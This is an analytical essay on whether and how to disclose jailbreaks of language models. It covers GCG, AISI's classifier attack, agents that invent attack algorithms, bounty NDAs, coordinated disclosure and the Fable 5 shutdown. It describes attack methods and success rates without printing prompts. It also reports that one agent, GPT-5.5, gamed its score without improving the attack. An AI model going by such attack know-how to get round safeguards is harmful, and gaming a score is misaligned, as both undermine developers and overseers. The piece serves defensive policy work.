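Using a finished attack string takes no skill. Zou and colleagues argued in 2023 that releasing a few more would still do little harm, because hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating widely. But that depends on which models those jailbreaks work on. If they fail on the best-defended models, a new prompt that works on those models matters much more than the number of prompts already available would suggest. Zou and colleagues limited their claim to "the time being" and expected the risks to grow as models began to act autonomously.

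It is harder to judge whether attackers would soon find an attack themselves, because people looking for one can miss an attack that seems simple in hindsight. Zou and colleagues thought that any dedicated team would have found theirs, since the techniques were simple and similar ones had already appeared. Yet earlier attempts using similar methods had done much worse. They suspected that this was because researchers had concentrated on easier problems, such as fooling text classifiers.

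Some attacks are discovered twice. An independent researcher who wrote a jailbreak in September 2025 later found that Pliny the Liberator had separately written one around a similar pretence. But both are unusually good at writing jailbreaks. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, since a government might rediscover a technique that most would-be criminals never could.

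Private reports help only if the recipients act on them. The same researcher reported the jailbreak to every affected company that could be reached. Some fixed the problem, while others later released new models that were still vulnerable. Publishing the prompt might have forced them to respond, but the researcher applied milder pressure by publishing the success rate for each model and keeping the prompt secret. However, attackers can also use these figures to choose which models to try.

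Misuse can start within minutes of an attack prompt going online, long before even a fast company can retrain its classifiers. A company warned in advance can block the attack before anyone else sees it, so this delay is usually a reason to postpone publication rather than keep the attack secret permanently. Permanent secrecy is easier to justify if the fix won't reach the people at risk, as with old copies of an open-weight model, or if a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

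### The case for publishing

Attack research needs outside checking more than most research does, because success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts and the choice of judge. Meade and colleagues could check Zou and colleagues' results because the method was public.

Checking a result doesn't always require publishing the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI both worked with AISI to reproduce its attack in private. But if only selected people can check a result, whoever holds the attack chooses them, and a company has an interest in how its own product performs. One compromise is to publish the method and let outsiders test it on open-weight models. Meade and colleagues mostly tested this way, and they found the method's limits without needing a string that worked on a commercial product.

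Another reason to publish is that companies can't fix some weaknesses one case at a time. AISI gave this reason in February 2026, when it described its attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026). AISI said the attack exploits basic properties of classifiers, so developers can't simply patch it, and people who use classifiers for other purposes should know about it too.

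Shevlane and Dafoe's framework suggests the opposite conclusion, because publication gives defenders little to work with if there is no good fix, as with research on how to make a virus that no vaccine can stop. Davies and colleagues can answer that companies have a defence, though not a patch, since they can look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each exchange separately. This is a good reason to publish the weakness together with the defence, but not to publish attack strings, and AISI withheld its working ones.

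Supporters of publication also say that attackers will rediscover an attack anyway, so secrecy only keeps defenders ignorant. A similar dispute arose in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that rediscovery by attackers matters, but they think researchers should ignore the chance that a colleague will publish the same thing. If everyone used that chance as a reason to publish, nobody would ever hold anything back. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This works among people who share the field's norms, but it has less force with jailbreaks, because some of the people who find them are hobbyists who post them for fun or reputation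 and may not care what researchers have agreed.

Finally, many defenders aren't on any notification list. A researcher can write to a handful of large developers, but not to every business that runs an open-weight model or has built its own filter. Publication may be the only way to reach them, but most of these businesses couldn't do much with a paper about an attack. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest putting extra work into defensive tools and publishing those rather than the attack. Dziemian and colleagues did something close to this after the prompt-injection competition. They released the software for running its tests without most of the attacks, so anyone can use it to test a model but has to supply their own attacks.

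### Agents that devise attack algorithms

Withholding code makes little sense if a machine can easily write it. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to invent better versions of GCG, the search that Zou and colleagues used to make their suffixes. The researchers gave each agent 33 published attack methods, their scores, and a program that tested new methods with a fixed amount of computing. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, wrote the code, ran it and read the score, typically for about 100 rounds.

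One test targeted gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that sorts messages into safe and unsafe. The best method written by Claude Opus 4.6 got 80% of 40 new requests about weapons of mass destruction past the model, compared with 47.5% for the best published method.

In another test, agents developed methods on three small models by trying to make the models output random tokens. The researchers then used the best of these methods to attack Meta-SecAlign-70B, an unrelated model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. The attacks succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning. The injected text only had to make the model print one word.

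The researchers ran the new algorithms again on Meta-SecAlign-70B, using its own gradients, instead of reusing the finished strings from the small models, so these results don't demonstrate transfer. An attacker can run the algorithms this way on any open-weight model, but not on a closed one.

The experiment weakens the case for withholding code once the algorithm is public, since an agent can write the code itself. Agents may also make AISI's precautions obsolete sooner. Davies and colleagues watched experienced engineers try to build the attack from the published paper and concluded that doing so would take substantial further research, but engineers with better agents might need less time.

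Each new attack algorithm that researchers publish, by contrast, may give other people's agents more to build on. When the researchers repeated the experiment with agents that started with only GCG and an internet connection, the agents did worse. Claude Opus 4.6's best error score was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library (lower is better), and GPT-5.5's was 6.03, compared with 1.06. Even in the restricted run, Claude Opus 4.6 made progress partly by finding another published method online. Most of the agents' improvements came from combining and tuning existing methods, and new ideas were rare.

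The researchers still released all their attacks and code. They argued that the methods need white-box access and aren't a great advance in jailbreak strength, and that secrecy would only help attackers "who would find them anyway". That last argument fits badly with their own results, because the agents found much less without the library. The need for white-box access is a better reason to publish, although it doesn't protect businesses that use open-weight models such as the two targets.

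An unskilled attacker couldn't easily have repeated the work. The agents used a computing cluster, and the researchers had to step in when GPT-5.5 found a way to get a good score without improving the attack. But Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, so an attacker with enough hardware could run the whole process without any company seeing it. The researchers regard their results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

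Developers can use such agents too, and the developer of a closed model can give an agent full access to the model's parameters before release, which an outside attacker can't. The researchers argue that nobody should trust a new defence that hasn't survived this kind of test.

### What researchers have released

Actual decisions have varied a great deal.

| Who decided | Most usable artefact released | Main reasons given |
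|---|---|---|
| **Zou and colleagues, 2023** | Finished strings and code | Any dedicated team would find the method |
| **JailbreakBench, 2024** | An archive of finished prompts | Researchers can test defences on the same attacks |
| **Davies and colleagues, February 2026** | An outline of the algorithm | Defenders need to know that they should monitor requests in bulk |
| **Dziemian and colleagues, March 2026** | 95 finished attacks on an open-weight model | The attacks support research on resistant models |
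| ***Claudini*, March 2026** | Code for every new method | The methods need white-box access |
| **An independent researcher, 2026** | The general techniques and each model's success rate | The techniques were already public, and people should know which models are weak |

Zou and colleagues' paper is less consistent about disclosure than the table suggests. Its ethics statement says that disclosing the research in full is important. Elsewhere the paper says that it avoids quoting full prompts to limit harm, but an appendix prints complete attack strings beside the chatbots' answers. The researchers had told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the work beforehand and expected the printed examples to stop working. They doubted that anyone knew how to fix the underlying problem, so the code probably helped attackers for longer than the examples did. The code was also useful to defenders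 as a test.

AISI released much less. It gave the companies at least six weeks' notice, and published neither code nor the strings that worked on their products. It also held back techniques that made the search faster and more stable, and the hand-written jailbreaks it used to get past the main models' refusals. The paper does print one example string, with some characters replaced by question marks. That string apparently came from a test on a simple classifier that AISI had set up itself. Davies and colleagues thought capable attackers were probably exploring similar ideas already, so they expected those attackers to learn little from the paper's outline.

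The independent researcher's case shows that an artefact can be dangerous without looking like an attack. The researcher had written a program to produce realistic transcripts of misbehaving AI agents to train monitors, and planned to publish the code. Two or three hours of changes turned one of the program's prompts into a jailbreak that accepted any harmful request. The jailbreak later worked on models from several companies. The researcher withheld the prompt and offered a fuller account to affected developers and government safety institutes.

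These few cases don't show a trend towards secrecy, since the competition's organisers withheld nearly all their attacks in the same month that the *Claudini* researchers released everything. The two decisions are easier to reconcile given how much work was left to the reader. Most of the competition's attacks were finished text that somebody could paste into an email, and many worked on commercial products, whereas the *Claudini* code needs a downloaded model and a lot of computing.

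In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, who usually posts what he finds, withheld a jailbreak. By then the restrictions on Fable 5 had shown that news of a jailbreak could do harm even if nobody copied it. Katie Moussouris, quoted by Willison, said the testers in that case had used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had deliberately planted flaws. She argued that the restrictions hurt American cyber defence because defenders need the model to find and fix such flaws. A researcher deciding what to announce may now have to consider how officials will react as well as what attackers will do.

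### Publishing only what doesn't transfer

The competition's organisers published 95 of the 2,679 attacks in their collection, or about 3.5%. These attacks had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, and on none of the closed models. This could be made a general rule that an attack should be published only if it doesn't transfer.

The rule gives researchers authentic examples of how people disguise instructions in emails, code and web pages, and these attacks will probably fail if someone pastes them into a leading commercial product. The rule is also based on the right property, because an attack's usefulness to a stranger who copies it depends on where it works.

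But the attacks still work on Qwen3 VL, so any business that runs the model as an agent without further protection is exposed. The rule protects customers of closed models but not the users who are least likely to hear about the attacks.

A failed transfer is also weak evidence that an attack doesn't work on a model. In the replays, the researchers ran each attack once on each model. If an attack has a 10% chance of working on each of eight closed models, independently, it will fail on all eight 43% of the time and so qualify for publication. Somebody who then tries it 20 times on one of those models has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester would need about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that an attack works less than 1% of the time on a given model.

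Nobody can withdraw an attack once it is published, and it could also work on models released later. New models from leading companies tend to resist old attacks better, but companies also release smaller and cheaper models, and other businesses build products on open-weight ones. An attack that failed on every closed model in March could work on a new product in December, particularly one based on a Qwen model.

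Small edits can also turn a failed attack into a successful one, as Zou and colleagues found when they reworded the requests that GPT-3.5 had refused. A reader could start from the 95 published attacks, much as Yang and colleagues started from a suffix that worked on a weaker copy of a model. This would give the reader a head start on a live search, though the target's owner might notice the search.

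The rule gives the wrong answer for code, because testing whether strings transfer reveals little about what the program that made them can do on a new target. The algorithms from *Claudini* defeated Meta-SecAlign-70B without needing any of the strings that the agents had produced on small models to work on it.

The rule also removes the attacks that defenders most need. A defence that blocks all 95 has stopped only attacks that the closed models had already resisted, so its score will probably overstate how well it works. To address this, the organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave AISI and its American counterpart the full collection. Other researchers can ask to have a model tested on the full collection.

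A more careful version of the rule would require many runs on each model, reworded versions of each attack, and tests on the open-weight models that businesses use. This would catch most of the attacks that a single replay misses, but it would still cover only the models that exist on the day of publication.

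## Reporting attacks that affect several developers

A researcher who decides not to publish a jailbreak prompt still has to tell the developers whose models it works on. Software researchers do this through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the affected developers first and publish after a fix or an agreed delay. This works well when the researcher knows whose products have the flaw and each developer can remove it. When an attack transfers between AI models, the researcher often can't identify everyone at risk, and some developers have no way to protect copies of their models already in use.

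### Coordinated disclosure in software

A typical case has five steps:

1. The finder sends the supplier a private report that explains how to reproduce the flaw.
2. The supplier acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The two sides agree on an embargo, a period during which neither tells the public.
4. The supplier writes and tests a patch.
5. The supplier releases the patch with an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and tells users what to install. The finder can then publish too.

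Embargoes vary in length. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give a few months as the older norm. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the company's policy for flaws it finds in other people's software, sets a target of 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, or less if a patch comes out sooner. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026) reports that one open-source security mailing list allows at most 14 days.

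If several suppliers have the same flaw, the first one to release a patch may reveal it to people who want to attack the others, so someone has to coordinate the releases. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has done this since 1988. It takes in reports, helps the affected suppliers agree on fixes and an embargo, and publishes advisories once the fixes are out. No supplier can keep a finding secret indefinitely. According to Moussouris, in *Insights*, the first disclosure involving many suppliers concerned a flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in DNS, the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. Suppliers released their patches together in July 2008.

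AI has made some software maintainers doubt that embargoes are still worthwhile. In April 2026 one maintainer, Jeremy Stanley, suggested on the mailing list that if a researcher has used a language model to find a flaw, others can easily find it the same way. Dahlman replied that this depends on what the search cost. Somebody might have found the flaw with a small model on a home computer, or Anthropic might have spent tens of thousands of dollars looking for it. He added that dropping the embargo wouldn't produce a fix any sooner.

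Dahlman's test also works for jailbreaks. If a prompt takes ten minutes to find by hand, others will probably find it during even a short embargo. They are much less likely to repeat a search like AISI's, which took hundreds of thousands of queries.

### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

A software researcher can often tell which products have a flaw by checking which ones contain the faulty code. Nobody can check a closed model this way, so someone who finds a jailbreak has to try it on each product. Even a diligent researcher will miss most of the small businesses that have built products on a rented or downloaded model.

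Each trial may also break the company's rules, since most developers forbid users to seek harmful answers. Companies often promise not to sue security researchers who follow certain rules, but this promise, called safe harbour, may not cover jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) combines the promise with rules for testing websites and computer systems, and lists adversarial testing of models among its exclusions. The company still invites people to report jailbreaks to a separate email address. In 2024 OpenAI extended safe harbour to research on its models, provided that researchers followed its policy. Each promise binds only the company that makes it, so someone who tests a prompt on several companies' products needs a promise from each company.

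Confirming a report is harder too, because a model may respond differently each time. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, write that when Google's staff can't reproduce a reported fault, they don't know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the fault appears only about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, a tester who tries 50 times has a 60% chance of never seeing it.

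Fixes for jailbreaks are seldom complete, so it isn't obvious when the embargo should end. Ideally, the finder would test some variants after the fix, but this requires sending more forbidden requests. One company's fix also doesn't protect another's customers, because each company has to retrain its own classifier. However, companies can share training examples, and Peng and colleagues showed that one example of a technique can be enough to block most attacks of that kind. The working prompt is therefore the most useful information to share, although it is also the most dangerous if leaked.

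For an open-weight model, the embargo may achieve very little, because old copies stay vulnerable. The finder can publish a general warning that businesses running the model need an extra filter, but cannot set a date after which the prompt itself will be safe to release.

All this applies most strongly to an attack built offline, since the developers may have seen nothing before the report arrives. If the finder built the attack by querying one company's product, that company has the queries in its logs and may already have noticed them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions that the company keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study and counter jailbreaks. An early report could help its staff find the full series of queries and look for similar ones from other accounts, but after a month much of that evidence may be gone.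 A finder will probably think first of the company whose product they were testing, but other companies whose products the prompt also defeats have no record of those queries.

### A prompt that works on three companies' products

Suppose a researcher uses an open-weight model on their own computer to build a prompt that gets the model to give detailed help with biological weapons. The researcher then tries the prompt on products from companies A, B and C, and it works on all three.

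All three companies need to know, preferably on the same day. If only A knows, B's and C's customers stay exposed, and anyone who notices that A has started blocking a certain style of prompt may try it elsewhere. The open model's developer should be told at the same time. It can't repair downloaded copies, but it can test its next release for the same weakness, and it may know which companies host the model for others. Because the answers concern weapons, a government testing body such as AISI should also be told, but public disclosure can wait.

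Reporting first to a company that pays could limit whom else the researcher can tell. Suppose A runs a bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws, on the same terms as Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and may not reveal any jailbreak outside the programme without the company's express consent, even after the company has fixed it. They are allowed to say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Read literally, the agreement would stop the researcher from giving the prompt to B, C, the open model's developer or AISI, and from describing it publicly once A had blocked it.

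A court might read the terms more narrowly, since the researcher had the prompt before signing and built it on somebody else's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position on telling other companies legally ambiguous. Anthropic is much clearer in its separate policy on ordinary security flaws, where it asks finders to report to every affected AI organisation and says it will never try to restrict such reports. But Anthropic wrote that policy for flaws in its computer systems, so a participant in the jailbreak bounty can't safely rely on it.

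The safest order is therefore to tell every affected developer through channels that require no agreement, and then consider a bounty. The researcher could lose the bounty this way, because Anthropic pays for novel jailbreaks and a company could decide that a prompt its competitors already have is no longer novel. The researcher could instead ask A for written permission to tell the others before submitting anything.

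It is also hard to decide when the embargo should end. Suppose A blocks the prompt in two days, B takes three weeks, and C never replies. If the researcher publishes when A is ready, B's customers are exposed for another 19 days. Waiting for C could delay publication forever. A fixed deadline, agreed at the start, at least stops the slowest company from setting the date for everyone. The researcher can also leave the prompt out of the publication, because the open model will still be vulnerable.

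### What the companies accept

| Programme | Jailbreaks it covers | Top reward | What the finder may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's biology bounty** | Universal ones, for biological risks | $50,000 | No findings, under the NDA |
| **Anthropic's model safety bounty** | Universal ones, for biological threats | $35,000 | No jailbreaks without consent, even fixed ones |
| **Anthropic's cyber programme** | Those that unlock cyber help from Fable 5 | None | Findings, once the timing is agreed |
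| **Bounties at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI** | None | None | Not applicable |

OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty a continuing private programme in July and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Researchers apply to join and sign an NDA. In the earlier version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the NDA covered all prompts, responses, findings and communications. Entrants had to find a single prompt that would get answers to five biology questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. Anyone could paste in and reuse a winning prompt, so the company has a good reason to keep it secret until it has a fix.

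OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, but it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) accepts prompt injections that take over another user's agent if they work at least half the time. That threshold makes reports easier to check, but it leaves out attacks that would succeed after a few more tries.

Anthropic gives its bounty participants free access to a test version of its model and classifiers to search for jailbreaks with permission. It judges how harmful the answers are using an internal rubric. People outside the programme have had other ways to reach the company, including the email address for jailbreaks and, as of January 2026, a web form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats, described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report such a jailbreak directly. They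 are right that outsiders lack clear legal protection, but their claim is too strong if it means that outsiders have nowhere to send a report.

The cyber programme, which Anthropic started after the dispute over Fable 5, is much more open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. They think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is more open about cyberattacks than about biological weapons. The company may also have a safety reason, because software owners can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model reveals, but there is no equivalent fix for people's vulnerability to a pathogen.

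Google gives several reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its bounty. Brown and Jaycox explained in 2024 that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to judge. Google pays the first person to report each flaw, but it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. The number of jailbreaks for any given model may also be unlimited. When Google launched a new AI bounty in October 2025, it kept the exclusion and told SecurityWeek readers, in effect, that a reward programme was the wrong way to handle problems with content. It still encouraged people to report these problems through its products.

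These reasons justify not paying for each jailbreak better than they justify having no proper place to report one. The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session also fails for weapons, because the likely victims are other people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools in Google's products, which let them mark a response as unsafe or report it as unlawful but gave them nowhere to explain the method behind it. They also dispute Google's view that fixes need long-term work, since a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

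Google's bounty, though, has been less restrictive about secrecy than the other two. Finders who want a reward must allow time for a fix, but Brown and Jaycox say "we buy bugs, not silence" and that the company doesn't try to control what people disclose.

Meta limited its bounty to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data, according to Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still listed Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks. xAI (now SpaceXAI) directs jailbreak reports to an email address separate from its paid bounty. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

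### The argument over confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. The bounty's test questions are about biological weapons, and details of the classifiers would help an attacker get past them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also accept that publishing a jailbreak before a fix could cause serious harm.

They object to NDAs that never expire. They think an NDA should cover harmful responses and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. It should also let researchers tell governments and other affected companies. A jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model. Lasting secrecy may give the second company's customers some protection, but they would be safer if their supplier knew about the jailbreak.

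Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more suspicious of the companies' motives. A company that grades jailbreaks by its own private rubric can understate them to protect its reputation. It may also fear creating a record that someone could use to sue it, a risk that legal scholars raised in 2024. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that an unanswered email is weak evidence of such motives, because a safety team may just be short of staff. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has more experience of the reporting system than most critics and some stake in how it changes.

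A researcher bound by an NDA might still reach other companies indirectly. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can share information about jailbreaks and defences under an agreement the Forum arranged. Company A could pass the prompt to B and C if all three were members. The researcher could not check whether A had done so, and the businesses running the open model would hear nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement.

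### The Fable 5 episode

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive security work, and offered Fable 5 to the public. A source close to the company told the news site Axios that the government had known about the release in advance and had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

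Amazon's researchers soon found that Fable 5 would help fix flaws in code it had refused to review. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), so up to that point the case was ordinary coordinated disclosure.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of other companies' leading models. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reported that it was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test Fable 5. At least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning, according to Axios.

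The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, with no earlier warning and no details of the threat. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade the company. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model.

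At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. The department counts giving a foreign national access to a model as an export, even inside the United States, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was trivial because the demonstration had found a few simple flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence". People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the main worry was that Fable 5 would write proofs of concept, short programs that show how to exploit a flaw. Defenders use these to understand flaws, but attackers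 can build on them. Officials regarded Mythos as more dangerous than any other model on the market, and a source familiar with their thinking accused Anthropic of dismissing the report instead of acting on it.

After reading Amazon's paper, Moussouris sided with Anthropic in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She said that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. She is an expert on disclosure, but she read the paper at Anthropic's request and believed that no other outside expert had read it.

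Amazon's researchers had obtained code for exploiting one flaw. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the same wording might have got the model to produce for other code. Anthropic also ran the tests itself. The company says that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

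Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended with the controls still in place. Over the following days, it worked with the government on the new classifier, which passes blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic blocked the specific technique, but the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, so Moussouris was right that a fix would hinder defenders somewhat.

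On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. There were more than 100 of them, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks.

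Nobody had posted Amazon's prompt when the government acted. An embargo prevents strangers from copying an attack, but it doesn't control what a recipient does with the news, and here one recipient, the government, could force the product off the market. Anthropic received Amazon's finding in a technical report, while the government learned of it through a chief executive's phone call. The two had no agreed way to compare how serious they thought it was. The wording became public on 15 June, when Moussouris described it on her company's site. Fable 5 was offline by then, and attackers didn't need the trick for the weaker models, so publication probably helped them very little. But the private warning led to users losing access for more than two weeks.

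The directive could discourage private reporting. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it might make AI companies less open with the government. Finders may also hesitate to report a minor jailbreak if they think officials will shut down a product they rely on. A company that wanted to hurt a competitor might have an incentive to report even minor jailbreaks in the competitor's product.

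### Proposals for a better system

Several proposals for disclosure came before the Fable 5 dispute. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) called for standard reports of AI flaws, legal safe harbour for the people who find them, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI also suggested adapting software disclosure programmes to attacks on AI safeguards. A standard report would help someone who has to notify several companies. Safe harbour would help less unless most companies offered it, because testing whether an attack transfers means testing other companies' products.

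Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to start by accepting jailbreak reports all year round, publishing their grading rubrics and narrowing their NDAs. They also want finders to be able to appeal a grade to an independent expert. Companies could do most of this without waiting for their competitors. But an attacker might use a very detailed rubric for biological weapons to learn which answers matter most, so some of it would have to stay private.

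Their longer-term proposal is a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would coordinate reports of jailbreaks as CERT/CC does for software vulnerabilities. It would check finders' identities, grade their reports, tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help finders publish, pay them from a developer-supported fund, and publish how long each fix took. In the three-company case, the researcher would send one report instead of five and would have no duty of secrecy to A alone.

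Such an organisation would hold working jailbreaks for many products, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. It would need permission to test each report on every major model, or it wouldn't know which developers to tell. Because developers would pay for the bounties, they could pressure it by threatening to withdraw. It couldn't make a company fix anything, though publishing how long each company took would embarrass the slow ones.

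FLARE-AI, an early version of part of this system, appeared in July 2026. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other American universities built the open-source tool, which sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. This avoids creating a new institution and having to win companies' trust in it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the tool still depends on AI companies choosing to take part. CERT/CC has also dealt mostly with flaws that suppliers can reproduce and patch, so its staff may have to learn to judge a jailbreak that works one time in 20.

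CNAS wants the US government to receive reports itself. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would reproduce each jailbreak, try variants, test them on models across the industry, assess the danger and authorise public disclosure. If this system had existed in June, officials could have run Amazon's prompts on weaker models before issuing the directive. The agencies could also find out which other products an attack works on, because they could arrange access that an independent researcher lacks.

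One problem is that the same government can punish the company a report concerns. According to Herrera and Nolan, *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. An agency in that position may find it hard to persuade companies that its assessment is neutral. Government control over publication could also keep a finding secret for as long as an NDA does. Foreign developers of open-weight models may not want to cooperate with an American intelligence agency.

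An executive order of 2 June 2026 had already set up a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and after the dispute Anthropic promised to take part in it. The clearinghouse gives officials somewhere to send information about software flaws that AI models find, but it doesn't necessarily cover a jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons.

None of these schemes would get a private warning to most businesses that run open-weight models. A public advisory could give them the name of the vulnerable model and the kind of filter to add, without printing the prompt.
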